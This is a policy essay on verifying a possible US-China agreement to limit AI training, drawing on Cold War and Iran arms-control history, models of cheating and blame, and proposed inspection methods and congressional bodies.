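In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could help guide a national missile defence. Krasnoyarsk was far inland, but the Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space.

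The United States discovered the radar years before it could operate, so verification prevented almost all of the harm. The argument took much longer to settle. Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was almost certainly a violation, but the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not admit it until October 1989. In the meantime, American hawks could cite the radar as proof that Moscow cheated, while others could call it a badly placed warning station of little military value, and both had a point. Reagan still signed the INF Treaty during the dispute, so a known violation of one agreement need not prevent another with stronger checks.

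### When inspectors report compliance

Under the 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and admitted more inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement was partly meant to lengthen the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb, from a few months to about a year, so that other countries could react. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits, although Iran twice slightly exceeded its heavy water allowance. President Trump still withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018.

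Trump objected that important limits in the Iran nuclear agreement would expire, that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups, and that Iran had lied about its past nuclear work. Inspectors' reports could not settle most of these complaints. Verification protects a leader against the charge that the rival is cheating, but not against the charge that the terms were bad. An American president could face the same attack for signing an AI agreement that froze training but left China free to build up chips or autonomous weapons.

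The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was politically vulnerable from the start. That September, 58 of the 100 senators voted to advance a measure rejecting it, two short of the 60 needed, and no Republican supported the agreement. President Barack Obama avoided a treaty vote, which made the agreement easier to adopt but also easier for his successor to abandon. Critics also attacked a procedure that could delay inspectors' access to a suspicious site for up to 24 days. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, after the American withdrawal, so its conduct while the agreement was intact is better evidence about verification than its later conduct.

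### Inspections can reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why rivals often don't agree to as many inspections as they need, even when better inspections would help both sides. An agreement needs enough transparency to show that a country is complying, but the same transparency may show an enemy how to attack or outbuild it. When an agreement needs more transparency than a country can safely allow, the two sides can't reach one, even if both would prefer to.

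Their model asks how good monitoring must be to deter cheating. Let λ be the chance that a secret arms effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. Let G be the gain from success, k the cost of trying, and S the reward for compliance that a cheat would lose. Leaving out the discounting of future pay-offs, cheating does not pay if

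[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

With G = 100, S = 40 and k = 5, monitoring must catch at least 22% of unfinished efforts if a secret effort has a 20% chance of success in each period, and at least 79% if the chance is 40%. These numbers are illustrative, but AI is difficult to monitor for the same reason. As researchers find ways to train strong models with fewer chips, secret projects can succeed sooner, so inspectors have to catch more of them.

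Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on cases that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Checking those would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its defences were. In the INF talks, American officials first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty relied partly on a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

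In Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and interview the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes, but the same office protected him from assassination. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. They argue that he obstructed inspectors because he feared for his safety, and they reject the Iraq Survey Group's view that he wanted Iran to believe he still had weapons. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

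This problem is even worse for AI laboratories. An inspector who learns a missile's range doesn't gain a missile, but a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model. Training methods and customers' data are also valuable, and a list of data centres would help an enemy choose targets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe a dilemma with technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Governments want to limit the military uses without giving up the civilian ones. AI inspectors would have to look inside commercial data centres to tell military uses from civilian ones.

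Suppose that admitting inspectors exposes secrets, and that the country loses 10 points as a result whether or not the rival cheats. If the inspectors detect cheating early, this loss lowers R from 40 to 30 and raises C from 20 to 30, so the country's threshold drops from 67% to 50%. A loss of more than 16 points would push the threshold below 40%, its level without inspectors, and the country would do better not to admit them.

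### What inspectors could check in an AI agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by RAND researchers, divides verification into four questions: whether the declared models came from the declared computing, whether they meet the agreed rules, whether known data centres are doing anything undeclared, and whether there are hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations of the first three kinds but only 30% of the last, the real chance of detection is about 30%.

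Information about compliance can come from security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as electricity use. It can also come from whistleblowers, spies and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues think the methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, although those methods depend on someone being willing to talk. They expect that determined states could evade the technical methods until research has advanced much further.

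Harack and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, are more optimistic about timing. They judge that countries could not verify rules on data centre computing in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort. Devices attached outside the chips might need only several months of focused work, while new features inside chips would take several years to spread. If a government began in early 2027, five years of work would end in early 2032, too late for the hypothetical 2029 agreement in Plan A but in time for its hypothetical 2035 pause.

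Their plan addresses the secrecy problem with a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard. Each developer's computers would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short code that identifies data without revealing it. The developer would later bring the data to the neutral centre, where software would check it against the code and test whether the training obeyed the rules. Inspectors would see the result but not the data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have already demonstrated a simpler exchange in which each party kept its data private. It relied on "confidential computing", a security feature of recent chips that he warns was not designed to resist a great power.

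Several newer experiments are at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the electric current feeding an Nvidia H200 chip during training, customer use and non-AI work, including training hidden inside supposed customer use. A country's data centres contain far more chips, and a cheat could try to disguise their electrical patterns. The same research can help cheats, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges.

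Hidden data centres are probably the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can usually find a site with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and looks like any other building with air conditioning. Inspectors cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The lower figure rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

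How much this matters depends on how strict the agreement is. Existing proposals would ban training runs above 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 arithmetic operations. If each H100 performs 10^15 operations a second and training uses 35% of that capacity, a hidden site would take the following times to reach each limit.

| Limit on one training run | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 3 days | 8 hours |
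| 10^25 operations | 33 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 operations | 9 years | 11 months |

Inspectors could therefore enforce a loose limit with some confidence, while a strict one might fail within weeks. But a loose limit will gradually allow more dangerous models as training methods improve.

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory, so governments could follow new chips from the factory. Older chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count that traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and they think roughly a million would still have no known owner after further work.

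*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export controls to test methods that a later agreement would need, such as inspections and audits of what cloud companies rent out. The bill to track Nvidia's chips abroad might therefore lead to tools for verifying an agreement with China. But Beijing is unlikely to welcome inspection methods that began as a way to keep chips from it.

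Some promises will remain very hard to check. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a limited extent even after five years of work, since no armed force wants a rival examining its weapons' software. The Shenzhen understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions is close to this category. Even full access to a model might not settle whether it is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors use physical measurements that experts on both sides accept, and that researchers have no equivalent for AI.

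### When the evidence is unclear

Inspectors will more often find something odd than catch a rival cheating outright. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival is cheating. In a given year, inspectors would report something suspicious 90% of the time if the rival is cheating and 20% of the time if it is honest. After a suspicious report, the chance of cheating rises to 53%. That is below the country's verified threshold of 67%, so the sensible response is to keep the agreement and investigate, but the leader's opponents will say that inspectors have caught the rival and the leader is doing nothing.

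Further investigation can resolve much of the doubt. If a clean result is three times as likely to come from an honest rival as from a cheat, finding one lowers the chance of cheating to 27%. If investigators find more evidence that is three times as likely to come from a cheat, the chance rises to 77%, and the leader should probably leave the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest steps that governments could agree on in advance, such as asking for an explanation, inspecting the suspect site more intensively, looking directly at the code, demanding that the rival switch off some data centres during the inquiry, or imposing part of the penalty. A leader who follows an agreed procedure can better answer accusations of doing nothing.

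Some critics think governments will not follow such procedures. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington avoids confronting violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps to agreements long after its rivals have stopped. The five years between the public accusation over the Russian cruise missile and the American withdrawal support this view. Reagan's accusation against Moscow over Krasnoyarsk, which came within months, counts against it. The critics' best point is that detecting violations does not protect a country if its government won't act on them.

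Other opponents may reject any achievable standard. They may demand proof that China has no hidden data centre, which no inspector can provide. Brown's standard is more reasonable: verification is adequate if the country would discover dangerous cheating in time to respond. Leaders who promise perfect verification to win votes for an agreement are easier to attack when the first ambiguous report arrives.

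A rival may also stop cooperating. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts how Russia suspended its part in New START's inspections and data exchanges in 2023. Baker and colleagues note that parties could agree to treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. This would spare a leader from proving what the rival was hiding and let the public see who had broken the agreement. But a refusal would be a poor guide to the rival's motives, since Saddam obstructed inspectors without having the weapons they were looking for.

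### A way out

An exit clause limits the harm of cheating by letting a country resume development without breaking its word. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the INF Treaty both allowed a party to withdraw with six months' notice. The Iran agreement had a more forceful provision called snapback, which let a party alleging serious violations restore United Nations sanctions without facing a veto. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025.

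Exit clauses can also weaken an agreement. A country that expects its partner to leave after the next election has less to lose by cheating now, and Beijing has seen an American president abandon an agreement that inspectors said the other side was keeping. A graduated clause would reduce this risk. For instance, after an unexplained finding, each side could resume a fixed amount of training while inspectors investigated, and both would stop again if the inspectors found no violation.

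The traditional six months' notice of withdrawal would be too slow for AI. In Gan's model, once a pause has lasted two years, a trailing rival could catch up in less than six months, so a president who discovered cheating and gave notice could lose the lead before the notice expired.

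## Which institutions could correct a one-sided error?

Inspections and exit clauses protect a leader who has already signed an agreement. Other institutions could help while the leader is still deciding, by improving the estimate of q (the chance of cheating), adding a missing point of view, spreading the blame, or making the first commitment smaller. Any of these corrections can go too far. After the missile gap, American forecasts of Soviet forces went from much too high to much too low.

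### Paying someone to disagree

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small department, known as Ipcha Mistabra (Aramaic for the opposite view), to argue against its own assessments. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews a history of the department that three authors with intelligence experience wrote partly from internal documents. They found the department more effective when the intelligence chief trusted its head. Its constant challenges also strained relations with the analysts, who knew the details better, and attempts to copy it in Israel's other intelligence services largely failed.

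In 2023 the department faced the kind of danger it was created to spot. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the department's head warned four times in three weeks that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, might soon start a confrontation. He sent two notes to senior military and political decision-makers and repeated the warning in two meetings. The army still believed Hamas was deterred. On 7 October Hamas led an attack that killed 1,200 people, and the military's own inquiry found that intelligence had vastly underestimated Hamas for years, according to DW. The account of the warnings comes from a letter the officer wrote after the attack, but he says the notes were widely distributed, so others could check it.

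People tend to discount objections from a critic whose job is to object. Suppose commanders think there is a 20% chance that the prevailing view is wrong. If the critic always objects, commanders learn nothing from the fact that the critic objected, though they may learn from the arguments. If the critic objects three times as often when the view is wrong as when it is right, an objection should raise their estimate to 43%.

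In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups thought more creatively when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that using a devil's advocate led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. An assigned critic therefore seems to help, but less than someone who sincerely disagrees.

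Devil's advocacy can challenge either too much trust or too much suspicion. In 2023 the Israeli department argued for more suspicion, while a similar office in Washington today would probably have to argue that China might keep an agreement. Team B, by contrast, had a mandate to look only for reasons to be more alarmed.

In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, a system that relies on real disagreement. The president hears from officials who believe in competing options, and the national security adviser manages the debate neutrally. If one side has less information, staff or access, the adviser makes up the difference, and if nobody supports a serious option, the adviser finds someone who does. George thought the system needed rough equality among the advocates, the president's own attention and enough time for debate.

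Presidents can easily prevent dissenting advisers from correcting an error. Jost and colleagues describe how leaders may include a "domesticated dissenter" to make a settled decision look debated. They also note that President Lyndon Johnson excluded his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, from discussions on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation.

One dove may not change much. If a group of advisers averages 0.6 on Jost and colleagues' scale of hawkishness and a newcomer who scores 0.3 does a tenth of the talking, their model predicts about 9% fewer conflictual decisions. Even that reduction assumes that the correlation between advisers' hawkishness and conflictual decisions is causal. Another reason for doubt is that groups were found to be as biased as individuals, although those groups had no manager helping the weaker side.

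Israel's experience supports George's concern about equality. According to the Hoover Institution, every Israeli public commission that has considered who should warn the government of war has made the same central criticism, that the dominance of military intelligence prevents competing analysis.

### Keeping score

Intelligence agencies also try to improve judgment with structured techniques such as the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list several explanations and compare each piece of evidence with all of them. This should help an analyst who gives China's hostile acts more weight than its friendly ones, but when David Mandel and his colleagues tested 50 intelligence analysts in 2018, those who had learned the technique were slightly less accurate than those who had not. In the same study, adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging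 them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

Scoring forecasts helps too. In a tournament that the US intelligence community funded from 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers forecast world events, and researchers scored each forecast by the squared gap between it and the outcome. Less than an hour of training improved scores by 6 to 11%, and working in teams also helped.

In the earlier example, six of nine advisers said 45% when they privately believed 35%. If 35% is right, saying 45% worsens an adviser's expected score only from 0.2275 to 0.2375, so it would take many scored forecasts to expose the exaggeration. Anonymous written estimates would work at once, because the president would see an average of 38%.

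An agreement that is never signed has no outcome to check, so scorers would have to judge advisers' predictions on related events. An adviser who predicts those events well may still be wrong about a secret training project. Scoring penalizes excessive trust as much as excessive suspicion, but a precise average could make a president too confident in a guess.

### An agency that speaks for restraint

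Congress created the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, at President Kennedy's request. Its director advised both the president and the secretary of state, so arms control had an advocate whose main job was not building weapons or managing alliances. This mattered in the negotiations for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Many State Department officials wanted to keep open the option of a nuclear fleet shared with European allies, which Moscow opposed. The agency's first director, William Foster, pressed for the treaty instead, and President Johnson eventually dropped the fleet plan.

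In 1975 Congress began requiring agencies that wanted money for nuclear weapons or other large military programmes to submit arms control impact statements, which described how each programme would affect negotiations and existing policy. The first statements, in 1976, were so thin that members of Congress complained they did not meet the law's requirements. Later ones were fuller and gave legislators material for questions, but it is hard to find a case where one stopped a weapon.

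The arms control statements resembled environmental impact statements but lacked their main source of power, which is court review. Opponents of a dam can sue if the government's environmental statement is inadequate, but the 1975 law barred courts from reviewing arms control statements. The statements also came from an administration that had already decided to ask for the money.

The agency's influence depended on the White House. Senator Henry Jackson thought the 1972 arms agreements with Moscow were too generous, and after he pressed for changes, the Nixon administration cut the agency's budget by about a third and replaced most of its senior officials. Reagan later chose directors who were sceptical of arms control. In 1999 the agency was merged into the State Department, as Senator Jesse Helms had wanted. A president who feared looking soft could therefore weaken the agency when its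 advice was most needed. The agency could also be biased in the other direction, because its job was to reach agreements, which gave it a reason to favour signing and to excuse violations.

### Sharing the blame

By early 1983 Congress had rejected several plans for basing the MX, a missile that carried ten warheads. Reagan appointed a bipartisan commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, and former defence secretaries from both parties advised it. In April the commission proposed putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, developing a small missile with one warhead, and seeking arms control that rewarded both sides for putting fewer warheads on each missile. It also played down the "window of vulnerability". Congress released money for the MX the next month, after Reagan assured key legislators that he would adjust his position in arms talks.

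The commission protected both parties politically. Democrats could vote for a missile because the same package supported arms control, and Reagan could change his negotiating position without seeming to give in to them. But the compromise included new weapons, much as Obama promised military spending to win votes for New START. The bargain was also less durable than the commission had hoped, because in 1985 Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles in silos.

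Spreading the blame can go too far. In the draft agreement, if a commission cut the leader's share of the blame for misplaced trust from 90% to 10%, the leader's threshold would rise from 18% to 67%, well above the national threshold of 40%.

Senate leaders Bob Dole and Robert Byrd set up the bipartisan Arms Control Observer Group in January 1985, shortly before new talks with the Soviet Union began in Geneva. Its members visited the talks and received private briefings from the negotiators, but did not negotiate. They could raise objections while the terms could still change, which would have been useful to Carter with SALT II. Senators who had followed the talks for years also found it harder to claim that the president had surprised them. The group may have helped the INF Treaty through the Senate, although Reagan's reputation and the favourable terms probably mattered more.

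The observers offered no lasting protection. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning nuclear tests, after Republican leaders scheduled the vote at short notice. The Senate had given the treaty little attention in the two years since President Bill Clinton submitted it.

Governments could also change what they investigate afterwards. Unlike the Agranat Commission, a balanced review would examine offers the government refused as well as agreements a rival broke. Robert McNamara, the former US defence secretary, tried something similar in 1997, when he and other former officials met their Vietnamese counterparts in Hanoi to discuss missed chances to avoid or end the Vietnam War. The meeting came more than 20 years after the war, too late to affect the politicians responsible.

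Timing matters because of the burden-of-proof rule that Ashworth and Shotts described. Suppose a leader is 90% sure that the rival would comply with an agreement, and voters have a 70% chance of seeing that the agreement worked. Signing is the safer way to stay in office only if voters also have at least a 41% chance of learning before the election that a race was unnecessary. Even a prompt review could rarely give voters that chance, because the best evidence would be in the rival's files.

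### Making the first bet smaller

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for enemies to reduce tension without a treaty. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond, while keeping enough weapons to retaliate. If the other side responds, the first takes a larger step. Osgood called the method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

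In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet press printed his speech, and by August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. The announcement was probably not the only cause, since the two sides had been discussing a ban for years and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Neither side agreed to inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised.

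A small step is useful if honest rivals and cheats respond to it differently. Suppose a leader puts the chance that a rival is cheating at 50%. If an honest rival would reciprocate 90% of the time and a cheat 30% of the time, a matching step lowers the estimate to 25%. If the cheat is patient and would reciprocate 80% of the time, the estimate falls only to 47%. The steps should therefore be ones that a cheat has strong reasons not to match. Admitting inspectors to one large data centre would be a better test than a speech about cooperation.

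GRIT also requires a leader to concede first, which voters punished most in Mattes and Weeks's experiment. A hawk could do this with less loss of support, but a dove might need the rival to concede first.

An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, but it also weakens the advantage an agreement has from already being in place. Voters can blame whoever withdraws from a permanent treaty, but a treaty with an expiry date can end through inaction. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Governments could also put expiry dates on competitive measures. The proposed ban on Blackwell chip sales has one, so Congress would have to defend a decision to renew it.

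Incident channels risk even less, because each side gives up only a little secrecy. They address the illusion of transparency by giving a government a way to explain itself. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* author Christopher LaRoche, who pointed out that if AI agents broke into Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. The talks in September also covered faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A channel works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A rival could also use a channel to lie, so a reassuring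 message should lower q only a little until other evidence supports it.

### What Washington is considering for AI

Trump's Super Intelligence Task Force first met on 15 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its 120 days would end in mid-February. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees: reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and responsibility. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, is leading a study of the risks. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the final report will cover subjects ranging from standards for advanced models to the consequences of excessive regulation.

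The task force could improve the estimate of R, the cost of a needless race, by showing how dangerous fast development is. It plans to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But none of the three committees is charged with making the case for an agreement with China. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that Congress has not authorised the task force. Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have backed a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. A law would make such a board harder to abolish, but the arms control agency was also backed by a law and lost much of its influence during its 38 years.

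Proposals in Congress are closer to the Observer Group. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, suggested one in a 19 November letter to the two candidates for leader of the Senate's incoming Democratic majority. Chris Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with the House. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told the Associated Press that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader. He had not taken a position. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their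 own authority.

A select committee would share the blame for an agreement only if both parties felt responsible for it. Hickenlooper wrote in his letter that the committee would help make Democrats the party Americans trust, which gives Republicans a reason to stay out. He did not mention China. A committee like the Observer Group would need equal numbers of members from each party and regular briefings on the talks with Beijing.

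A committee would have to decide how much of its work to do in public. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that Schumer's nine closed AI forums in 2023 gave technology executives privileged access and left no full public record. They prefer public hearings like those of the 9/11 Commission. Public hearings help voters judge the evidence, but senators may find it easier in private to admit doubts about their party's position. A committee could take expert testimony in public and hear from negotiators in private.

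Congress already plans to investigate failed controls. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to ask Nvidia's chief executive why its most advanced chips ended up in China, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). The same committee could ask how the US government responded to China's offers, including the 2025 proposal for a global AI organisation.

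Van Hollen and Hickenlooper also want independent evaluators to test leading developers' systems. The test results would help a president estimate how much harm a race could do, but would be little help in judging whether China would cheat. Evaluators who depend on the companies for access or income might understate the danger.

Governments may also need to test the AI systems that advise them. In CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan describe a study with 66,473 data points on how AI models respond to foreign policy crises. Qwen2, a Chinese model, chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time, and the American models Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory. Some models were more likely to recommend escalation for the United States, France or Britain than for Russia or China.

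These are older models, and a 45% rate does not prove bias, because escalation may have been the right choice in some scenarios. Different advice for different countries in the same situation is better evidence of bias. Jensen and Atalan propose that both governments test such systems for escalation bias before using them in military or crisis decisions. The tests should count excessive caution as an error too. If several advisers rely on the same model, they may share its mistakes, which would make their agreement look more convincing than it is.

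### One proposed limit, three devices

Trump gave no details of the guardrails he announced with Xi, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Suppose the two governments draft an 18-month limit on the size of training runs, with some inspections. As before, the country loses 60 points if it is cheated for the full period and 40 if it races needlessly, and both losses build up steadily.

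The first device is an anonymous vote among the nine advisers, which puts q at 38% instead of 45%.

The second is a bipartisan Senate observer group that has seen the draft and Beijing's offers. Suppose its involvement cuts the president's share of the blame for misplaced trust from 90% to 50%, and raises the share for misplaced suspicion from 30% to 40% because more people would know about a refused offer.

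The third is an expiry date. The limit lasts six months and continues only if the inspections look clean, which happens 90% of the time with an honest rival and 30% of the time with a cheat. If the rival cheats, the country loses 20 points in the first six months and has a 30% chance of losing another 40, for an expected loss of 32. If the rival is honest, there is a 10% chance that the limit ends by mistake, which loses the country 2.7 points on average.

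| Choice when q = 38% | Expected national loss | President's expected blame without observers | President's expected blame with observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 24.7 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| Sign for 18 months | 23.0 | 20.7 | 11.5 |
| Sign for six months, then renew if clean | 13.9 | 11.5 | 6.8 |

The six-month limit is best for the country, but a president who cared only about blame would race if either the observers or the expiry date were missing. The anonymous vote matters least, because even at the spoken estimate of 45%, the six-month limit would bring slightly less blame than racing (7.8 against 8.8).

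The three devices do not make this president too trusting. The six-month limit benefits the country as long as q is below about 54%, but the president would sign it only if q is below about 48%. This result depends on the assumed blame shares, and stronger protection from blame could reverse it.

### Would such bodies tie a leader's hands?

Voters elect a president to make these decisions, and a permanent body that favours agreements might frustrate a president they chose to be tough. This objection is strong against an agency that can block a decision, but most of the institutions here only give advice, and presidents have easily ignored, excluded or dismantled them. The Observer Group's members were themselves elected. A bipartisan commission raises a different democratic problem, because it can help a president avoid deserved blame. Publishing its reasons and each member's vote would let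 voters hold someone responsible.

Critics might also say that these bodies would make softness towards rivals permanent. The arms control agency shows that this worry is reasonable but easy to overstate, since Reagan put sceptics of arms control in charge of it. It would help to separate the officials who negotiate an agreement from those who judge whether the rival is keeping it, and to apply the same rules in both directions. If officials must explain how a limit on AI could let China overtake the United States, they should also have to explain how a new chip control or military AI programme could provoke China. Anonymous estimates and scored forecasts would apply to both claims.

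Such rules would help hawks too. If the advisers' private estimate of cheating were 60%, a president under pressure to sign a popular agreement would have good grounds to refuse. Any of this would be harder to achieve in Beijing, because outsiders cannot see how Xi's advisers argue, and a Chinese official who publicly doubts the official line takes a much greater risk than an American one.
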